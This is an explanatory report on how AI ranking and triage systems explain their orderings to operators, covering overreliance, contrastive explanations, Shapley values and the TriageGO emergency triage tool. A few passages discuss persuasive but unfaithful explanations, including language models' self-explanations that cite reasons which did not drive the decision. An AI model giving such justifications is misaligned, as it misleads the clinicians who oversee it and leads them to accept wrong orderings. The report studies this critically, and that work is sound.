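# How AI Systems Should Justify Priority Orderings to Skeptical Operators

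## Orderings, explanations and what to measure

A priority ordering ranks items by how soon someone should deal with them. Hospitals rank patients this way, ambulance services rank calls, and security teams rank alerts. AI systems now do some of this ranking. Suppose an AI system in an emergency department places patient A ahead of patient B. The nurse in charge has looked at both patients, thinks B is sicker, and asks why A should go first. Urgency levels raise the same question, because a patient at level 2 goes ahead of a patient at level 3 even when nobody has compared the two directly.

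The nurse here is the operator, the person who receives the ordering and can accept or change it. A good answer to the nurse's question would persuade the nurse to accept the ordering if the system is right, and help the nurse notice the mistake if it is wrong. But an answer can be designed to persuade the nurse in both cases, so it is important to decide what counts as success before comparing kinds of explanation.

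### Four outcomes

For a single pair of patients, the AI's order is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or reverses it. Accepting a wrong order is overreliance, reversing a right one is underreliance, and reversing a wrong one is error catching. Compliance means accepting the AI's order whether it is right or wrong, so it combines overreliance with the best outcome, which is accepting a right order.

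In an invented example, an AI orders 90 of 100 pairs correctly. One operator accepts every ordering. Another accepts 81 of the 90 correct orderings and reverses 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct orders accepted, of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong orders reversed, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| AI orders accepted in all, of 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Pairs in the right order at the end, of 100 | 90 | 89 |

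The first operator beats the second by one pair on total accuracy but has contributed nothing, since the hospital would get the same 90 pairs right if the list went straight to the doctors. The second corrects 80% of the AI's errors but also reverses nine orders that were right.

Which operator a hospital should prefer depends on how good the AI is. Let p be the share of pairs that the AI orders correctly. The first operator ends with p. The second ends with 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.1p. The two are level when p is 8/9, about 89%, so the example sits just above the break-even point. At 70% the first operator ends with 70 pairs right and the second with 87. (This assumes that the second operator's habits stay the same as the AI gets worse, which is a convenience; a worse system might make mistakes that are easier to spot, or harder.)

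Hospitals have used systems well below that point. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an outside check of a sepsis model already in clinical use, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means that if you pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis about 63 times in 100. By the arithmetic above, accepting everything would leave 63 of 100 such pairs in the right order, while the second operator's habits would leave about 86. A nurse has good reason to doubt a system like that, and an explanation that removed the doubt would do harm, so higher compliance alone does not show that an explanation has succeeded.

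*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in judging language models' answers. A reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without reading any justifications, so the paper uses a balanced score that gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones. Research on human reliance on AI has been slow to address this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) searched for experiments that objectively measured whether people rely on AI when it is right and refrain when it is wrong, and kept 22 studies out of 729 search results. Several of the excluded studies had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches towards its advice. Of the 22 studies kept, 20 tested novices, so most of this evidence comes from people unlike an experienced nurse.

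Acceptance also doesn't show whether the AI had any influence, since a nurse who accepts an order with A first might have put A first anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each person's initial decision with the one they make after seeing the advice. It counts over-reliance only when someone starts out right, sees wrong advice and switches. This report uses a broader definition that covers every wrong order an operator accepts, so figures from the two counts are not directly comparable.

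### Automation bias

Trained people accept wrong advice partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. With a ranked list, the nurse makes an error of commission by sending A in ahead of a sicker B because the list ranks A first. An error of omission occurs when nobody checks on a patient near the bottom who is getting worse.

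Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how often 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree missed unsafe prescriptions and withheld safe ones. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, each with one unsafe prescription. In some cases the software flagged that prescription, in others it missed it and flagged a safe one instead, and in the rest it did no checking. Without alerts, students missed the unsafe prescription in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, and wrong alerts raised it to 78%. Students withheld a safe medicine in 64% of cases when the software wrongly flagged it, against 7% when there were no alerts.

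The researchers had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had put a drug reference one click away, but the students still made errors. Looking things up may not be enough to prevent them. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after consulting all the information they needed to reject it. The experiment concerns alerts about single prescriptions, but I would be surprised if omission errors were rarer with orderings, since a low rank amounts to a suggestion not to look.

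Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a case that involves a ranking. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department consults a diagnostic system for chest pain. It gives one diagnosis a likelihood of 76%, a second 13%, and eight others the remaining 11% between them. The doctor treats the patient for the first, but the patient has one of the eight, for which that treatment is dangerous. They suggest that overruling the system may feel to the doctor like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. The percentages also give the doctor no reasoning to challenge, whereas an explanation might.

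### One-sided and contrastive explanations

Suppose the system tells the nurse that patient A has chest pain, a fast pulse and a history of heart disease. All of this may be true and may have raised A's rank, but if patient B has all three too, the nurse still doesn't know why A goes first. This is a one-sided explanation, which lists reasons for the AI's choice without comparing it with an alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call such explanations "unilateral" and regard them as the usual design in decision support.

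A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B?" by giving only the differences that matter between the two. Here, the explanation might be that A's heart tracing has changed since arrival and B's has not. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, so the fact is A being at the front and the foil is B being there instead.

Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* sets out what such an answer has to contain. His example is why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's untreated syphilis explains this if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed it and Jones didn't. Lipton requires the explanation to cite a cause in one history that has no counterpart in the other. He prefers this to David Lewis's looser rule, which only requires a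 cause of the fact (Smith's paresis) that would not have been a cause of the foil (Jones's paresis). Smith's syphilis would never have caused paresis in Jones, so it satisfies Lewis's rule even if both men were infected. A triage system that followed Lewis's rule could cite A's chest pain as the reason for ranking A above B even if B also had chest pain.

Changing the foil changes the answer. In another of Lipton's examples, a drought explains why India had a famine in one year rather than in others, while a lack of food reserves explains why India had one rather than other countries. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and psychology, passes on a classification of contrasts that fits triage well:

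- Why is A urgent rather than routine?
- Why is A first while B is second?
- Why is A first now, when A was fourth an hour ago?

The doubtful nurse is asking the second question. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, separates it from the first because it compares the case with a second actual case instead of an imagined outcome. This is useful to an operator in practice, because the nurse can walk over and look at B. But people often leave the foil unstated. A nurse who asks only "why is A first?" may be comparing A with B or with somebody further down, and the system has to ask or guess which.

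Lipton also left open a difficulty that constantly arises in triage. Real cases usually differ in several ways, and some of the differences support opposite orderings. For example, A's heart tracing has changed, but B is older and has lower blood pressure. An explanation that gave only the differences in A's favour would look contrastive but omit what made the nurse doubtful. If the aim is to catch errors, the explanation must also include the points in B's favour.

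Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which give a small change in the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, B would have gone first if A's tracing had been normal. Buçinca and colleagues note that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes. This applies to a single pair, which has only two possible orders.

### Faithful, persuasive and verifiable

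A contrastive explanation can still be false, or true but useless. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the model's decision. It is persuasive if it makes people more likely to agree with the decision, even when the decision is wrong or the reasons given aren't the real ones. It is verifiable if it helps the reader tell right decisions from wrong ones. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

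Holm and colleagues describe a model that predicted the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia and consistently rated those with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances of survival, so the model learned to associate asthma with low risk. A faithful explanation of such a score would have named asthma as a reason for the low rating. Most doctors would not have been persuaded, and their skepticism would have protected the patient.

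Suppose the same model gives a fluent explanation that cites a steady pulse and a clear mind. The doctor finds it sensible and moves the patient down the list. The explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, because the model based its ranking on asthma. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that language models' explanations of their own decisions can have the same flaw. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting models with rationales brought their explanations closer to human reasoning but made them less faithful. It also found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, so the extent of the problem varies between models.

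Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the goal is for a person to trust the system and act well. That holds only when the system's decision is right, and the doubtful nurse is still trying to find out whether it is.

One check on faithfulness is a counterfactual test, which changes one part of the input to see whether the decision changes. If deleting asthma from the record raises the risk score, asthma mattered. Researchers can repeat this over many inputs and summarise the results as a correlation. The test is less reliable with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same input can yield different outputs on different runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer, so one changed decision proves little. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead evaluates explanations by whether they help an observer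 predict what the model will do with related inputs.

A maze is the clearest example of verifiability. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an AI that answers whether a maze has a way out and highlights a path. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it hits a wall. They could still do so if a separate program had drawn the path afterwards, even though the explanation would then be unfaithful to how the AI reached its answer. A list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction is often faithful to the model but gives the reader no way to check the answer.

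Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this kind of checking, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant. They tabulate 29 experimental tasks. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three more, the pair also did better, but they did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

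Herrewijnen and colleagues take the opposite view of faithfulness, holding that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The disagreement shrinks when we consider who is acting. The nurse deciding between A and B needs facts relevant to that choice, whatever their source. A hospital deciding whether to keep the system needs to know what drives its rankings, so for that purpose a checkable reason that played no part in the decision is worse than no reason at all.

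Checking the reason given for an ordering does not verify the ordering itself. The nurse can look up A's heart tracing and confirm that it changed, but this does not settle whether the change outweighs B's low blood pressure. If the tracing had not changed, that would not show that B should go first, but it would give the nurse grounds to examine both patients again.

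## Computing why one item ranks above another

When a system ranks by a weighted sum, arithmetic shows whether A's heart tracing outweighs B's low blood pressure. Suppose the system scores each patient from 0 to 10 on three features, with 10 the most worrying. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the patient with the higher total goes first. With invented numbers:

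| Feature | Weight | A's score | B's score | A's contribution minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracing | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | +3.0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.3 | 3 | 7 | −1.2 |
| Age | 0.2 | 4 | 7 | −0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 5.7 | 4.5 | +1.2 |

The last column shows the nurse why A ranks above B. A gains 3.0 points over B from the tracing and loses 1.8 on blood pressure and age, which leaves A ahead by 1.2. If both patients had equally bad chest pain, it would add zero to this column however large its weight, so subtraction meets Lipton's requirement that shared causes drop out. Miller cites research suggesting that people select explanations in much the same way, by looking at the difference between fact and foil. The column also shows the points in B's favour as negative numbers.

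The same figures show what would reverse the order. A leads by 1.2 and the tracing has a weight of 0.5, so A's tracing score would have to fall by more than 2.4, from 8 to below 5.6. B's blood pressure score would have to rise by more than 4, from 7 to above 11, but the scale stops at 10, so no blood pressure reading alone could put B first. A nurse who believes that a low enough pressure should always take priority has therefore found a fault in the system, even if it ranked these two patients correctly.

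Moving more than 0.12 of the weight from the tracing to blood pressure would also reverse the order. A nurse who accepts all six scores and still wants B first disagrees with the weights, and re-examining the patients won't resolve that disagreement.

### Weights, scores and ranks

The weights alone can mislead. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for explaining rankings, gives the example of eight college applicants ranked by grades (weight 0.4), a test (0.4) and an essay (0.2). Bob scores 4, 5 and 5, and Dia scores 5, 4 and 4. Dia's lead in grades and Bob's lead in the test are worth 0.4 points each and cancel out, so the essay, which has the smallest weight, puts Bob ahead by 0.2. Saying that grades and the test make up 80% of the weight would be true but wouldn't explain why Bob ranks above Dia.

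A feature can also matter more to an item's score than to its rank. Pliatsika and colleagues examined a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by their publications. Interdisciplinary research did most to raise the score of Texas A&M, which came 34th, but systems research did most to raise its rank. A higher score improves a department's rank only if it moves the department past the one above. This complicates explaining why A is third more than explaining why A is ahead of B, because the difference between two items' scores determines which of them ranks higher.

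A mathematical result also supports subtraction. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) examines how to explain why one argument ends up stronger than another in a network where arguments support or attack each other and each has a numerical strength. It shows that the explanation must equal one argument's explanation minus the other's if it meets three conditions. First, it changes sign when the arguments trade places. Second, explanations add up, so that the explanation for A over B plus the one for B over C gives the one for A over C. Third, the comparison is tied to a plausible method of explaining single arguments. The paper leaves rankings of several arguments to future work.

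Many rankers are not weighted sums. If low blood pressure counts for more when the pulse is fast, its contribution depends on the pulse, so we can't explain a ranking by subtracting one patient's fixed contributions from another's. Pliatsika and colleagues instead swap features between items. To explain why Georgia Tech is fifth and Stanford sixth, they replace some of Georgia Tech's figures with Stanford's and see where the ranker puts the mixture. They repeat this for every combination of features and average the effect of swapping each one. These averages are called Shapley values. Georgia Tech trails Stanford in three of the four research areas but leads in systems, 7.8 to 5.4. By this method, its systems figure improves its rank by five places relative to Stanford, which outweighs the effect of the other features.

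This needs no access to the ranker's internals, but some hybrids may be impossible. Mixing the records of a child and an adult could produce a two-year-old with an adult's pulse and blood pressure, and how the ranker ranks that patient may reveal little about how it ranks real ones. The paper's fidelity test for pairs is also lenient, because an explanation passes if its numbers predict which item comes first, even if they credit the wrong feature. *RankingSHAP*, a related method for explaining whole lists, includes stricter tests of whether the attributions are correct and complete.

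### Entries that would swap two recommendations

Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, study what would reverse an ordering in a recommender system, which ranks films or songs for a user based on a profile of items the user has liked. When the system ranks item T above item C, they look for the profile entries whose removal would put C above T. In their example, the system recommends *Alien* above *Braveheart* to an invented user. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the profile puts *Braveheart* ahead. Other science fiction films in the profile, such as *Apollo 13*, matter much less.

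Trying every possible set of entries would take too long, since a profile of 30 films has more than a billion subsets. The researchers instead build on LXR, an existing method in which a neural network estimates how much each entry contributes to a single recommendation. Its output is a mask, which gives every entry in the profile a number between 0 and 1. Their simplest method takes one mask for T and one for C and combines them entry by entry:

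comparative value = (value for T) × (1 − value for C)

Suppose an entry has a value of 0.9 for *Alien* and 0.2 for *Braveheart*. Its comparative value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.72. An entry with 0.9 for both films gets only 0.09, because deleting it would hurt both. The top entries in the combined mask should therefore be those that support *Alien* but not *Braveheart*.

The product differs from subtraction in two ways. First, it obscures the strongest evidence for the lower-ranked film. An entry with 0.1 for *Alien* and 0.9 for *Braveheart* gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01, which looks like the score of an irrelevant entry, whereas subtraction gives −0.8. Second, it can score an entry that supports both films equally above one that favours *Alien*. An entry with 0.5 for both films gets 0.25, while an entry with 0.2 for *Alien* and 0 for *Braveheart* gets 0.2.

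The researchers also trained two networks specifically for comparisons, leaving the recommender itself unchanged:

- **CLXR-joint** runs the same network once for T and once for C and combines the masks with the product formula. Training rewards a mask if the entries it selects, taken by themselves, put T far ahead of C. It also rewards masks that keep T's score high, masks whose removal lowers T's score, and masks that select few entries.
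- **CLXR-tdlr** gives the network both items at once and gets a single mask back, with no product formula. Training rewards only a large gap between T and C, scaled by the gap between the first and tenth recommendations, and a short selection.

To test a mask, the researchers took each user's top recommendation as T and a random one from second to tenth place as C. They deleted the tenth of the profile with the highest mask values, ran the recommender again and checked whether C had overtaken T, then repeated the test with the top two tenths, and so on. Coverage is the share of users for whom C overtook T at any step. The second measure is the average number of entries deleted when this happened, and smaller is better. This average leaves out users with no swap, so a method that fails on the hard cases can look more concise than it is.

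The tests used 575,128 film ratings from MovieLens, 365,750 music ratings from Yahoo and 486,744 ratings from Pinterest, with 6,000 to 20,000 users in each dataset. One of the two recommenders tested, matrix factorization, represents users and items as lists of numbers and multiplies them to predict a match. The other, a variational autoencoder, compresses a user's profile and reconstructs it. Each cell below gives coverage, then the average number of entries deleted.

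| Recommender and data | CLXR-joint | CLXR-tdlr | Product of LXR masks | LXR mask for T alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization, MovieLens | 80%, 24 | 79%, 26 | 65%, 31 | 72%, 33 |
| Factorization, Yahoo | 81%, 7 | 80%, 10 | 63%, 10 | 78%, 11 |
| Factorization, Pinterest | 77%, 9 | 71%, 9 | 64%, 11 | 74%, 11 |
| Autoencoder, MovieLens | 92%, 21 | 85%, 27 | 82%, 30 | 82%, 30 |
| Autoencoder, Yahoo | 83%, 9 | 70%, 14 | 73%, 12 | 73%, 14 |
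| Autoencoder, Pinterest | 78%, 12 | 70%, 13 | 77%, 13 | 74%, 15 |

CLXR-joint had the highest coverage in five of the six rows. In the last row, the highest was ACCENT, an older method that estimates each entry's influence on the gap between the two scores, which reached 86% with nine entries. With matrix factorization, the product formula by itself had lower coverage than the mask for T alone on all three datasets, so CLXR-joint's advantage seems to come from training on comparisons.

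The *Alien* example makes the method look better than it typically is. It uses the autoencoder and MovieLens, where CLXR-joint needed 21 films on average, and few people would read a list of 21 films to learn why one recommendation ranked above another. Varasteh and colleagues suggest summarising these lists, for example as "25 Marvel action films". They also worry about explanations that depend on very popular items, since a user may find it hard to imagine not having liked *Star Wars* and *Titanic*. When they trained a version without the most popular 15% of items, coverage on the Yahoo data fell from 87% to 24% with matrix factorization and from about 80% to 26% with the autoencoder.

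When a swap does occur, the explanation is true of the recommender in a counterfactual sense, because the researchers deleted the entries and saw the order change. This test doesn't show that these were the only entries that mattered, or that no smaller set would have worked, because the search only follows the order given by the mask.

Applying the method to triage would take some redesign. Two films are scored using the same user's profile, but two patients have separate records, so deleting A's heart tracing changes only A's score. Deleting a finding is also different from making it normal, because a triage model might treat a missing tracing as a sign that nobody thought the patient needed one. The designers would have to substitute a normal result and decide what counts as normal for that patient.

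### Attribute lists and imitations

A simpler approach is to list the attributes in favour of each item. In *Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2024) subtract one item's attribute contributions from the other's and turn the result into sentences, as developers have also done for triage nurses. Using data on 215 business students in India, they ranked candidates by their probability of getting a job, calculated with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Candidate 00079 came fifth and candidate 00188 sixth. The explanation lists 00079's higher marks in two stages of secondary school, and 00188's higher degree mark and work experience. It includes the lower candidate's advantages because people tend to favour items near the top of a list even when the ranking is unreliable.

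The sentences deliberately leave out all numbers. An accompanying chart shows the size of each contribution, but someone who reads only the text sees two advantages for each candidate and can't tell how close the decision was. The model gave one candidate a 99.4% chance of a job and the other 98.7%. In the paper's scenario the recruiter has five interview places, and the cut-off falls between these two people. This seems to be the kind of pair the recruiter should look at again, but nothing in the text indicates that.

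These lists are faithful as long as the model that supplies the weights also produces the ranking. They can go wrong if a designer lists every attribute on which A scores higher, since the ranker may ignore some of them or count them against A. In the paper's second example, which ranks bank customers by how likely they are to leave, having fewer transactions moves a customer up the ranking. Cutting the list to the few largest differences can also hide several small ones that together decided the order. Castelnovo and colleagues leave nonlinear rankers to future work.

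Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Explanations of Recommendations*, build explanations from written reviews instead of the ranker's own features. Their system takes only the ranking scores from the recommender. It picks a sentence from an item's reviews that suits how the item's score compares with the user's ratings of other items, then rewrites that sentence. A recommender might rank a beer first because it is popular, but the explanation could praise its caramel aroma. The researchers say that starting from real reviews keeps explanations faithful, meaning true to the item's features. Faithfulness in this sense is a weaker property than identifying what produced the ranking, and the system doesn't always achieve it. In one example, the generated text describes a beer as hazy, following another reviewer, while the user's own review describes it as clear.

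They say that, ideally, readers of the explanations would arrive at the system's ranking. They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, by asking participants to pick the better of two beers from the explanations alone. Participants agreed with the actual order 57% of the time, compared with 72% when they read sentences from the users' real reviews. Two rival methods scored 56% and 53%. With 200 responses per method, the sampling error is about seven points either way, so the new method did barely better than chance and may be no better than its rivals. The actual order in this test came from users' real ratings, so participants who agreed with it were right. If the recommender's order were wrong, the same method would look for sentences that led readers to the wrong beer.

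Another approach is to fit a simple model that imitates the ranker, then explain the simple model. *A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* (Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from rankers that people can interpret directly, and reports that three of the four existing ranking explainers it examined relied on imitation. The simple model usually imitates the ranker only for cases similar to the one being explained, because it is unlikely to match a complex ranker everywhere. Lyu and Anand argue in *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* that a single simple ranker may be unable to do even this when documents can be relevant in several ways, so they use several simple rankers.

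The college applicant example shows how an imitation can mislead. A ranker that looks only at essays ranks the same four people at the top, in the same order, as the real formula. But an explanation based on this imitation would imply that Dia's grades had no effect, when they supplied 2.0 of her 4.4 points. The two rankings differ only further down, where Kat, who has top grades and a poor essay, is sixth under the real formula and last under the imitation.

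Varasteh and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters in practice. One of the methods they compared was LIME, which varies the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. Deleting the entries that LIME rated highest produced a swap for 56% to 68% of users, depending on the data and recommender, compared with 77% to 92% for CLXR-joint.

### Tests with people

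Most of this work has been evaluated only by computation. Castelnovo and colleagues and Varasteh and colleagues report no user studies, though Varasteh and colleagues plan one. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* also leaves user studies for later. Pliatsika and colleagues judge their explanations by computed measures such as fidelity. The beer study involved people, but they were not operators responsible for an ordering. Nobody has shown that operators catch more wrong orderings when these methods show them the differences between A and B.

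Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Comparative Explanations*, ran a small experiment on choices between pairs. Their method helps with design problems in which software proposes two candidates, a person picks the better one, and the software uses that choice to guide its search. The method explains each pair with a table of reasons for and against each candidate, without recommending either. For each candidate, the table lists the inputs and outcomes that influence the model's predictions more near that candidate than near the other.

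Participants made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them. The searches reached a mean utility of 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. The result with explanations matched that of a simulated chooser that always picked the better candidate. But there were only five participants, all AI researchers, and they all made the choices without explanations first, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement.

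The task also differed greatly from triage. It used an artificial problem with five inputs and four outcomes, and the researchers told participants that the aim was to maximise the first three outcomes. The outcome values were available even without explanations, so participants could have compared two candidates by adding three numbers, whereas a triage nurse has no such total to check a ranking against.

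Mean utility is a poor measure of error catching here. In a simulation on the same artificial problem, a chooser that got 6 of 32 choices wrong did as well as one that followed the explanations. The system also never recommended a candidate, so participants had no wrong recommendation to reject.

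## Emergency triage levels shown with written reasons

TriageGO, a tool that nurses use in several American emergency departments, recommends an urgency level for each arriving patient, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and shows the nurse a short written explanation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and in 2017 their hospital adopted it in place of the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that most American departments use.

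Under the index, patients at levels 1 and 2 are seen within minutes, and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate area for quick treatment. Patients at level 3 can wait a long time. Jeremiah Hinson and Scott Levin, two of TriageGO's developers, wrote in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, that level 3 patients make up 50 to 70% of the total. They also cite a study of 5.3 million visits in which nurses using the index put about one patient in three at the wrong level. So when a nurse disagrees with a tool, the nurse may be wrong.

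### From patient data to a level

The nurse enters the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint and five vital signs, and the software adds active medical problems from the health record. A model trained on the hospital's own past visits then predicts three probabilities, which Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define as follows:

- **Critical care:** the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care.
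- **Emergency surgery:** the patient has an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where they go after the emergency department.
- **Admission:** the patient stays in hospital.

*Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018) tested an early version on 172,726 past visits. That version used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of past cases.

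The tool uses cutoffs to turn the three probabilities into one level. A high enough chance of critical care or emergency surgery puts the patient at level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the chance of admission determines whether the patient is at level 3, 4 or 5. *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED* (2023), a white paper from the company that sells the tool, includes a diagram of this step but omits the cutoffs because they are proprietary. A nurse who doesn't know them can't tell whether a patient only just reached level 2.

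The software also calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction and turns the results into sentences. Hinson, quoted by Brooks in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, says the explanation gives the main drivers of the prediction. This makes it one-sided, because it doesn't compare the patient with anyone else in the waiting room.

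Much of the explanation repeats what the nurse has just typed, but it can expose a mistake. If it shows a pulse of 180 and the nurse counted 80, the recommended level depends on a typing error. It might also list an illness in the record that the patient forgot to mention. It can't include signs the nurse notices but has nowhere to enter, such as grey, sweating skin.

### Shapley values

The contributions are Shapley values, the averages that Pliatsika and colleagues used to compare university departments. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

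Suppose a patient has low oxygen and a fast pulse, and a model uses only these two inputs to predict the risk of critical care. With invented numbers:

| Inputs given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Low oxygen only | 10% |
| Fast pulse only | 6% |
| Both | 20% |

If oxygen is added first, it raises the risk by 6 percentage points and the pulse then adds 10. If the pulse is added first, it raises the risk by 2 points and oxygen then adds 14. Averaging over the two orders gives oxygen 10 points and the pulse 6, which together account for the 16-point rise from 4% to 20%. The two signs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits the extra risk equally between them.

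With more inputs the rule is the same:

Shapley value of input i = average, over every order of the inputs, of v(S with i added) − v(S)

Here S is the set of inputs that come before i in that order, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only those inputs are known. TriageGO has ten inputs if we count each vital sign separately and treat the medical problems as one. That makes 3,628,800 orders, so software for calculating Shapley values uses shortcuts. It typically leaves an input out by substituting values from other patients, which can produce impossible patients like the two-year-old with an adult's blood pressure.

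Shapley values describe how the model reached its prediction, but they don't show what would have changed the level. Suppose the cutoff for level 2 is a 12% risk of critical care. The table shows that the risk falls from 20% to 10% when the pulse is left out, so a counterfactual test would find that the patient moves to level 3 without the fast pulse. Subtracting the pulse's Shapley value of 6 points from 20% leaves 14%, which wrongly suggests that the patient would stay at level 2.

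### Before and after in three departments

Evidence from working hospitals is scarce. Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed such tools for nurses in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* and called their effect on patients' outcomes poorly defined. The main study of TriageGO, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025), covers 174,648 visits to three departments in one health system in the northeastern United States. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each introduction with the 180 days after.

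Nurses assigned levels quite differently afterwards. These shares come from counts that Levin and colleagues give in a later economic analysis of the same departments:

| Level assigned by the nurse | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses also became better at recognising the patients who turned out to need critical care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study. They did this while putting a smaller share of all patients in the top two levels, so they weren't just calling more people urgent.

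The improvement doesn't show which levels nurses assigned to the critically ill patients they still missed. Those patients are probably in more danger at level 5 than at level 3, and nurses were now using levels 4 and 5 much more often. Hinson (2023) reports that Johns Hopkins made a similar shift without added risk to patients at those levels.

The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 minutes of that drop to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The sickest patients gained most, with the high-urgency group going on to critical care more than two hours sooner, Jikguard reports.

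Other changes could have contributed to these results. The study compared the 180 days before each department began with the 180 days after, so for a department that began in May, it compared winter with summer. The COVID-19 pandemic was also changing who came to hospital. The staggered start dates help, because one outside event is unlikely to coincide with all of them, but there were only three departments. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors may explain part of the change.

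The outcomes may also depend on triage. Dana Sax, who led the study of 5.3 million visits, told Brooks that placing patients too high may influence the staff who see them next and lead to more hospital admissions. If a nurse chooses level 2 because of TriageGO, and doctors then admit the patient partly because of that level, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

Some of the researchers also had a stake in the product. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that Levin co-founded StoCastic, the company behind TriageGO, and that Hinson, a co-author of the 2025 study, was its chief medical officer. Beckman Coulter (2022), a diagnostics company, announced its purchase of StoCastic in October 2022, while the three departments were still introducing the tool. The 2026 economic analysis, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, discloses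 that Beckman Coulter's parent company, Danaher, funded the work and employs Levin and Hinson, who are both entitled to royalties from the technology. Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter.

### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation and then assigned a level themselves. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who agreed often generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while nurses who agreed less did worse than the tool on every measure. A hospital manager could easily read this as a reason to press nurses to follow the tool's recommendations.

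But a nurse who accepted every recommendation would only have matched the tool. The nurses who beat it must have done so in the cases where they overruled it, so their results are evidence for the value of error catching. (On a single measure this is less impressive, because a nurse can catch more critically ill patients just by moving lots of people up a level.)

The link between agreement and performance could also arise if the tool had no influence. Suppose the only decision is whether a patient belongs in the top two levels, and the tool is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and both ignore the tool. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the better nurse will agree with it on 74% of patients, because both are right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. The weaker nurse will agree with it on 56%. As in the study, the nurse who agrees with the tool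 more often does better than the tool, and the nurse who agrees less often does worse.

Taylor and colleagues say that the nurses who agreed more may have been better clinicians to begin with, and so better able to tell when to follow the tool. Differences between patients could also matter, since a nurse who sees many clear-cut cases will tend to agree with the tool and be right. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to know what triage level each nurse had in mind before seeing the recommendation.

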